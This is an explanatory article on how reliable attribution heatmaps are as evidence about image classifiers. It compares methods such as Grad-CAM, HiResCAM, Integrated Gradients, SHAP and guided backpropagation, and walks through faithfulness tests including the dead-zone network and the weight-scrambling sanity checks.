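# How reliable are explainable-AI heatmaps as evidence about image classifiers?

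## What does a heatmap claim about a model?

An attribution heatmap is an image overlay that scores each pixel or region by its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. Many papers call it a saliency map. The scores usually appear as colours, with red or bright areas for the highest. Heatmaps are among the main tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex models' decisions understandable. Developers use them to look for faults in a model, and a doctor may see one next to the model's reading of a scan. Still, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the maps are for.

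The models in question are image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a long list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and computes a raw score $S_c$ for every class $c$ it knows, such as "cow" or "sheep". A final step called softmax usually turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

A heatmap explains one class score, and it matters whether that is the raw score $S_c$ or the probability $P_c$. A probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a cat and a dog. Removing the dog changes the probability of "cat" because the share for "dog" shrinks, so a map for "cat" can have high values on the dog.

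### How the methods compute a map

An attribution method is the algorithm that produces the numbers in a heatmap. Five kinds are in wide use. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the class score being explained, which can be a raw score or a probability.

**Plain gradient.** In a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how strongly pixel $i$ affects the score. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used

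$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

and, for a colour image, took the largest of the three values at each pixel. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. A high value means that a slight change to the pixel would move the score a lot. The absolute value hides the direction of the movement. Even with its sign, as Kapishnikov and colleagues point out, a derivative shows sensitivity to change and does not directly reveal whether the pixel counts towards the class.

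**Integrated Gradients.** Gradients vanish where a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the input has plainly raised the score. Their remedy is to pick a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

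$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \left[\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(q(t)\big)\, dt\right] (x_i - x'_i), \qquad q(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$$

The point $q(t)$ is a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the image, and $\partial_i f$ is the partial derivative of the score with respect to pixel $i$. In the one-input network with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full rise. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

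The result describes the difference between two inputs, so it depends on the baseline. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that equals the baseline gets zero. With a black baseline, the map that Kapishnikov and colleagues computed for a black beetle left out the middle of the beetle and marked bright background instead. They combined a black and a white baseline to avoid this. Sundararajan and colleagues defended their formula by deriving it from axioms, general properties they thought any attribution should have. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They supply four sets of axioms that do single the method out within a class of attribution methods, but these results support the method only if one accepts the axioms.

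**Grad-CAM.** Convolutional networks, long the standard type of image classifier, process an image into feature maps, which are coarse grids recording where some learned pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most abstract but still have a position. Their method first computes the gradient of the raw class score with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$. It then averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per map, and finally adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

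$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The heatmap is as coarse as the layer, 14 by 14 cells in the networks VGG and AlexNet, and software stretches it over the image. Setting negatives to zero removes evidence against the class. Averaging gives each feature map the same weight everywhere, even if the network uses it in only one corner, so Grad-CAM can highlight areas that a network has no way of using.

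**Removal of regions.** Other methods change the image and record how the score changes, so they don't need access to the model's internals. The simplest is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image to find out whether a model was locating the object or just using its surroundings. The attribution of a patch $p$ is the fall in the score when the square covers it, $f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } p})$.

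Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many places at once. Their method multiplies the image by thousands of random masks $M$ that darken some parts and leave others visible. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the masks that keep it:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\,]$$

RISE creates smooth masks by enlarging small random grids, because masking single pixels independently can make the score jump for no visible reason. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts methods of this family into one framework, points out that the enlargement produces partly darkened pixels, but the formula holds exactly only for masks of zeros and ones. A pixel that the model ignores gets roughly the average score over all masks rather than 0, so only differences within a map are informative.

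LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, starts by dividing the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random selections of them, collects the scores, and fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the score from the list $z'$ of patches still present. The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

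where $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to altered images $z$ that are close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations with too many patches. The coefficients of $g$ colour the map.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are pixels or patches. Let $v(T)$ be the score when only the features in the set $T$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average effect on the score over all the sets it could join:

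$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $T$ come before $i$ if the features arrive in random order. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, only these values satisfy three conditions they consider desirable. Two of these are that the attributions add up to the output and that a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution. The proof does not determine $v$, which has to be defined for images with missing features even though the network can only run on complete ones. Lundberg and Lee define it as the network's average output over the values the missing features could take given the visible ones, then approximate that average by treating features as independent. An exact calculation needs $2^n$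 values of $v$, so programs compute only a sample of them, and for images they usually treat patches rather than single pixels as the features.

**Attention maps.** Transformers, the other main type of image model, cut an image into patches and turn each into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from the others, and a matrix of attention weights records in what proportions. The classifier finally reads one extra token that has gathered information from the patches. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), traces the weights from that token back to the patches. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the version for images. The method averages the weights of a layer into one matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, mixes in the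 identity matrix $I$ because each token also carries its own content forward, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

Rollout doesn't use the class score, so it produces the same map for "cat" as for "dog". It also assumes that tokens combine linearly according to the attention weights, although a real transformer does much other processing between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the map as a description of spread through attention, which can differ from what happens to the model's internal states. Chefer, Gur and Wolf made a class-specific alternative in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) by combining attention with gradients and with relevance scores passed backwards from the class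 score.

### One model, several correct answers

These methods can disagree even on a model with two inputs. One example is the class score $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, with the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. The inputs could represent a car's two headlights, where 1 means visible, 0 means absent, and one headlight is enough for a full score. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network of this kind to argue for DeepLIFT, which, like Integrated Gradients, measures differences from a reference input.

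At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, and the score stops rising once the sum reaches 1, so both partial derivatives are 0. Occluding one headlight gives $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$, and occluding the other also gives 0. Integrated Gradients follows the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the score is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each partial derivative is 1 until $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and 0 afterwards, so each headlight gets $\tfrac12$. The derivatives are undefined at $\alpha = \tfrac12$, but a single point doesn't affect the integral. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the headlights can be added. The first headlight added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets $\tfrac12$. RISE gives each headlight 1, because the score is 1 whenever that headlight is visible.

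| Method | Value for each input | Question that the value answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | How fast does the score change if this input changes slightly? |
| Occlusion, one at a time | 0 | How far does the score fall if only this input disappears? |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | How much of the rise from the baseline belongs to this input if all inputs grow together? |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | How much does this input add on average if inputs arrive in random order? |
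| RISE | 1 | What is the average score when this input is visible? |

LIME's result depends on how it weights the images. If all four combinations of headlights count equally and there is no penalty term, its linear fit gives each headlight a coefficient of $\tfrac12$. As the weighting concentrates on images close to the original, the case with both headlights missing has less and less influence on the fit, and the coefficients shrink towards 0.

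Shrikumar and colleagues present the zeros as a failure to capture saturation, which is fair if the aim is to divide up the score. But the zeros are exact answers to the questions in the table, and the mistakes come from reading the answer to one question as the answer to another. Two zeros don't mean that the model ignores the headlights, since covering both lowers the score from 1 to 0. Nor does a value of $\tfrac12$ mean that the score would halve if one headlight were covered.

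Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree here but differ in other cases. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the input that limits the score, while the Shapley value again gives each input $\tfrac12$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. The baseline can have as large an effect as the method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients returns $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and with baseline $(1, 0)$ it returns $(0, 1)$, because only the second input differs from the baseline. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that these need to be printed with the map.

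Their example also shows a limit of heatmaps. With baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives the product $x_1x_2$ and the headlight score $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ the same attributions at $(1, 1)$, and so do Shapley values, even though the product needs both inputs and the headlight model needs only one. Occlusion distinguishes them, giving 1 to each input in the product and 0 to each headlight, but on its own it would suggest that the headlights are irrelevant. One number per pixel cannot show that either input is enough. A map of regions also cannot show some other kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" based on the tint of the whole picture, which no list of present and absent patches can express.

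What a heatmap means also depends on which classes are being compared. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may matter for telling the two breeds apart but hardly at all for telling a dog from a cat, and most heatmaps aren't labeled with the comparison they show.

### Three readings of a bright region

People who look at a finished map tend to take a bright region in one of three ways:

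- **Dependence:** the model's output depends on this region.
- **Location:** the object is here.
- **Information:** this region carries information about the true label.

Dependence is a fact about the model, location is a fact about the photograph, and information is a fact about how images and labels are related in the world or in a dataset. All the formulas above except the one for attention rollout use the class score, so they are meant to measure dependence. None of the formulas includes the object's position or the true label.

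Researchers have long read heatmaps as showing where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect the pixels with the largest gradients to correspond to the object's location, and they entered a localisation contest with boxes drawn from their maps. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the locations of objects. The maps therefore tracked objects to some extent, as one would expect when a classifier relies on the objects themselves. But a classifier can also rely on an object's surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a car on a road, where the model may assign the label "car" partly because of the road. A map that highlights the road would then correctly show what the model depends on, but it would score worse when checked against the car's outline. Sundararajan and colleagues saw something similar in a picture of a cabbage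 butterfly, where their map also highlighted pixels on the leaf.

A photograph of a flock of sheep in the RISE paper gives a further example of how these readings differ. The network gave some probability to "cow", and the heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The "cow" output depended on that region, although there was no cow in it. The black sheep was also evidence for the label "sheep", but the network recognised only the white sheep and did not use that evidence.

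A cue can be informative about the label in one dataset and nowhere else. Ribeiro and colleagues found an example in a text classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Among the words it relied on was "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The word has nothing to do with either belief, and a classifier that relies on it will make mistakes on messages from elsewhere. An attribution method that marks "Posting" is working correctly, because it shows the user what the model depends on. A person who knows the subject has to judge whether the cue is a bad one.

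### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that many papers conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. For a heatmap, this means how accurately it shows what the output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, which for a heatmap means how well it matches what they expect the model to use. The paper is about language processing, but the distinction isn't specific to text.

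A heatmap must be faithful to count as evidence about a model, because evidence has to be able to differ when the facts differ. Suppose one cattle classifier responds to cows and another responds to grass. A method that outlines the most prominent object in any picture would produce a plausible map of the cow for both. The map would reassure a user of the grass classifier and give no grounds for telling the two classifiers apart. A faithful map of the grass classifier would mark the grass, which would look wrong to most people but be more valuable. Jacovi and Goldberg say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in legal settings, such as when a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

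Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness. If people already knew what the model relied on, they would not need the map. They also reject human-drawn answers as a standard, since these show what a model ought to use and don't help explain a wrong prediction. Maps can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would catch more errors, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. Highlights like these would not help someone find out whether an image classifier relies on grass.

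The alternative is to treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts matter and to test that claim on the model, for instance by deleting the highlighted parts and watching the score. Jacovi and Goldberg note, but do not endorse, an assumption behind such tests that the parts of an input contribute independently. The headlight model violates this assumption because what one headlight adds to the score depends on whether the other is visible. Partly for reasons like this, they expect no method to be faithful without exception. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two must differ on some inputs, and critics will always be able to find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given group of similar inputs. As the table of five answers shows, a degree of faithfulness also means little unless the question the heatmap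 is meant to answer is specified, since a map can be exact about the effect of removing one region and badly misleading about the effect of removing two.

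## Can a heatmap highlight things the model does not use?

A heatmap can mark regions that have no effect on the class score, and some attribution methods have formulas that cause this. Grad-CAM, for example, applies a single averaged weight to a whole feature map, including any parts that later layers do not use.

Two cells are enough to produce the error. Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map, with an activation of 1 in the top cell and 3 in the bottom cell, and the final layer computes the class score as

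$$S = 2\,a_{\text{top}} + 0\,a_{\text{bottom}} = 2$$

The whole score comes from the top cell. The gradients are 2 and 0, so their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies each cell's activation by this average, which gives $1 \times 1 = 1$ for the top cell and $1 \times 3 = 3$ for the bottom cell. The map is therefore three times as bright at the bottom cell, even though that cell doesn't affect the score. Averaging can also hide a negative effect. If the gradients are 4 and −2, the average is again 1, so Grad-CAM gives the bottom cell a positive value although its activation lowers the score.

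Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, described this flaw and proposed a repair. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies every cell by its own gradient:

$$H = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, HiResCAM correctly gives 2 and 0. The method has a proof of correctness for networks that end in one fully connected layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the cells plus a constant. The gradient at a cell is then the cell's weight, so the HiResCAM values are the terms of that sum.

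Many networks do not have the flaw. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each feature map down to one number before the final layer. Every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing, and the two methods produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer. The proof covers neither method for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG.

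### A network with a dead zone

Measuring the error requires a network with a region that certainly does not affect the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built one from VGG16, an older convolutional classifier. They removed its last pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and fixed all the weights connecting the lower nine rows to the first fully connected layer at zero. They then trained the network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

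Nothing in those nine rows can reach the output. The matching part of the photograph is smaller, because each convolution mixes neighbouring cells and carries some information from lower pixels into the upper five rows. The researchers traced the connections back and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, cannot influence any class score. The network still worked reasonably well, naming the right class for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the mask.

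The test images each contained two animals of the same kind, with one of them in the dead zone. For 100 images the researchers spliced the top of one ImageNet photograph onto the bottom of another, and for 100 more they used an image generator and cropped the results. A method that simply marks every animal of the predicted class would therefore mark the dead zone, whereas a faithful map has to leave it dark. For each enlarged heatmap $\Lambda$ they computed

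$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{dead zone}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Apart from HiResCAM, the methods in the table are Grad-CAM and relatives of it that choose the weight of each feature map in some other way.

| Method | Dead zone's share of the norm, spliced photographs (%) | Same, generated images (%) |
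|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These percentages are ratios of norms, not shares of the brightness. A map with a ratio of 22.7% has only about 5% of its squared values in the dead zone, since $0.227^2 \approx 0.05$. A map of uniform brightness would have a ratio of $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49%. Grad-CAM's maps were thus much dimmer in the dead zone than elsewhere, although they should have been black there. The results varied widely between images, with a spread of 13.4 points on the spliced photographs. EigenCAM had a higher ratio than a uniform map would have.

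Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a small untrained network in which the lower half of the final weights is zero. With $V$ filters, more than 20 of them, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell is at least

$$\frac{V - 20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the patch of the image that feeds the cell, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random weights, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the feature map before and after pooling. The bound is the same in the dead half as in the live half, and it is positive wherever the patch isn't black. Random weights average to zero, so the weighted sum at a cell is negative as often as positive. Grad-CAM's last step sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average. The experiment with VGG16 is more important because it shows the effect in a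 network that can classify photographs, where training could have removed it.

### What HiResCAM's repair costs

HiResCAM scores zero in the table, but its maps leave too much of the image blank. The gradient is zero in all nine disconnected rows, so the map is blank there. Once software has enlarged the 14-row map to the size of the image, those nine rows cover 61% of it, though only 24% of the image cannot influence the class score. The strip in between, more than a third of the image, can influence the score but is blank on every HiResCAM map of this network.

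The blank strip is consistent with the proof because the proof is about cells of the last feature map, whereas people read the heatmap in terms of pixels. Each cell's value depends on a patch of the photograph much larger than the small square the software colours for that cell. A dark area on a HiResCAM map therefore cannot show that the model didn't use the pixels underneath.

People may also prefer the less faithful map. Draelos and Carin trained versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the networks' averaging step, so that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would produce different maps, and showed paid online workers pairs of maps for 250 image-class combinations. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For "dog", they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 53% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%. In the ResNet version, Grad-CAM's averaging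 of gradients made its maps less faithful than HiResCAM's, which exactly reproduce the terms of the class score in such a network, but it also slightly increased their overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%).

The same error can make a sound model look faulty. For two lung abnormalities on CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These are single examples, but someone who trusted the Grad-CAM map could have rejected the model because of a fault in the heatmap.

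HiResCAM's proof doesn't apply to transformers, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives no reason to prefer HiResCAM there. The study compared seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. One test removed patches in the order of importance given by each map and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, HiResCAM 0.417 and a random order 0.512, where lower is better. Grad-CAM also did better in a test that restored patches to an empty image. However, the classifier was right on only 57% of a test set of 116 scans, and tests of this kind have problems of their own.

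### Scrambling the weights or the labels

The dead-zone experiment needs a specially built network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced tests that work on any network whose weights the tester can change. They reason that a heatmap meant to help find faults in a trained model must depend on what the model has learned. If the map hardly changes when a tester destroys that learning, the map cannot reveal much about what the model learned.

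In the weight test, the researchers replaced learned weights with random numbers and compared the new heatmap with the original. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output and moving towards the image, which took 17 steps in Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. The second network could only guess on new images, because shuffling had removed any relationship between image and label. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses produced the same heatmaps as one trained on the real diagnoses, those heatmaps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

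The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that produces much cleaner pictures, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its formula multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so with a black baseline the outline of a bright object remains even when the gradients are random. On Inception v3, a bird was still recognisable in the map after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the network.

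As a control, Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. Someone who sees a bird outlined in bright lines can easily conclude that the classifier recognised the bird by its shape.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. Grad-CAM passed both, yet it also highlighted the dead zone of the masked network. A map can change completely with the weights and still be wrong each time. This makes it hard to accept a conclusion in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a new image classifier. The researchers scrambled the classifier's weights, found that its heatmaps changed a lot, and took the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The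 result rules out that the heatmaps merely trace edges in the image, but it is little evidence that the model uses the highlighted regions.

### Why guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector

The explanation is a small change to how gradients travel back through a network. Most units in these networks apply the function $\max(0, t)$, called a ReLU, so a unit is either active or outputs zero. The plain gradient passes back only through active units. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient to be positive.

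Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed what the extra condition does in a network with random weights. Take one layer of filters, where filter $w_i$ is active on an image patch $y$ if $w_i \cdot y > 0$, and let $v_i$ be the weight that links the filter to the class score. The plain gradient at the patch is

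$$\sum_i v_i\, w_i\, \mathbf 1[\,w_i \cdot y > 0\,]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The random weights $v_i$ are positive and negative in equal measure, so the terms tend to cancel and the map is noise. Guided backpropagation replaces $v_i$ with $\max(0, v_i)$, and nothing cancels any more. All the active filters point to the same side as the patch itself, and their average is

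$$\mathbb E\big[\,w\,\mathbf 1[\,w \cdot y > 0\,]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

with $c$ the standard deviation of the random weights. The sum is therefore approximately a rescaled copy of the patch. Joined together, the patches give back the input image, whichever class score the user wanted to explain.

The effect requires many filters relative to the size of the patch each one covers. Convolutional networks meet this condition because their filters are small. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand are enough for a close copy. A network without such local filters produced only noise, even with 4,096 units.

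Training makes the copy look more like a line drawing. The first layer of a trained network typically learns edge filters, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. In VGG-16, though, this filtering was nearly the same for every class. In one example, a tiny alteration to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed sharply, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

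Other methods lose the class in a different way. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is a family of methods that start with the class score and share it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the variants that keep only positive contributions, each layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that a long product of such matrices, under mild conditions, approaches a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction. A small example shows the effect. Let four layers all use the same matrix $Z$:

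$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^4 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.575 & 0.567 \\ 0.425 & 0.433 \end{pmatrix}$$

An explanation of "cat" starts from $(1, 0)$ and ends as the left column, and one of "dog" starts from $(0, 1)$ and ends as the right column. The two are clearly different after one layer, $(0.7, 0.3)$ against $(0.4, 0.6)$, but practically the same after four. On a real photograph with VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

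Sixt and colleagues found that six methods besides guided backpropagation gave maps largely independent of the later layers, including LRP in its most common settings and Excitation Backprop. Of the methods they tested that pass their own scores backwards, only DeepLIFT did not fail. It tracks negative contributions and lets them mix with the positive ones. When the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too.

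*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that modified backpropagation methods have helped people detect spurious correlations, and argues that their maps show the input information used in a decision rather than scoring the inputs. On that view, a map naturally resembles the image. Most people read a heatmap's bright pixels as the most important ones, but they shouldn't read these maps that way.

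### What the scrambling tests depend on

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but argue that the choice of task can determine the result of a sanity check. Each MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit. A correct map for a trained network will mark the digit, and a map for a random network may mark it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The maps can therefore look alike even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs often have one large object in the middle, which could cause a milder form of the same problem.

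They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from an outline of everything in view. Later benchmarks with planted features use the same idea. In one task, each picture held a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another task, a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, appeared next to one from a different group, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. After training, the guided backpropagation map was bright on the espresso alone, while the map from a random network was bright on both photographs. Guided backpropagation passed these tests, as did the plain gradient.

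The evidence is mostly example pictures and is compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks trained for different purposes, whose filters had learned to let different things through, whereas the panda example compared two predictions of a single network. Guided backpropagation can therefore help to tell one trained network from another even if it can't show why a network chose "cat" over "dog". Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test is too weak to rank the many methods that pass it.

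The order of scrambling also matters, because guided backpropagation depends mainly on the early layers, and these stay trained until the end if the tester starts at the output. When Nie and colleagues randomised only the fully connected layers of VGG-16, the map barely changed, but it became blurry when they randomised only the first convolutional layer. In a completely random VGG-16, the map reproduced every detail of the photograph, including the background that the trained network had filtered out. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, reported almost no change whichever single layer they scrambled. The two papers used partly different networks, and Nie and colleagues judged their maps by eye, so the papers may disagree because they differ on how much a map must alter to count as changed.

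Whether a method passes this test depends partly on how similarity is measured. A common measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and −1 if the order is reversed. Suppose scrambling turns a map with the three values $(3, -2, 1)$ into $(-3, 2, 1)$. If signs are ignored, the maps are identical and the correlation is 1. If signs are included, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1. Something similar happened with Integrated Gradients on Inception v3. The correlation without signs stayed high, while the one with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Whether Integrated Gradients passes therefore depends on whether signs count, and many heatmap displays don't show them.

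Similar choices about how to compare maps arose in other papers. In some LRP variants, scrambling the last layer occasionally flips the sign of the whole map without changing its pattern. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the maps with one of them inverted and kept the higher similarity, so that a flip alone would not count as sensitivity to the model. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, the maps before and after scrambling were more similar under Pearson correlation, which uses the actual values, than under rank correlation. A pass or fail is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the scrambling order and the similarity measure.

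### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis of the time, activity in parts of the fish's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to be significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI has the same weakness. In its usage, a dead salmon is a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, for which a full analysis still returns an explanation. A randomly initialised network is such a system, and a tidy outline of a bird produced from one is the equivalent of the salmon's emotions. The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and to test it against explicit alternatives. The researcher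 chooses a number $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, which for a heatmap could be the correlation between the attributed importance of regions and the measured effect of changing them. The researcher computes $T$ for the trained network, then for $B$ randomised copies, and obtains a p-value from

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

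With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Making the copies requires no retraining.

The paper's own experiments are about language models rather than heatmaps. One of them used probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether the review was positive far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies of BERT. Someone who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the trained network with structure already present in the words.

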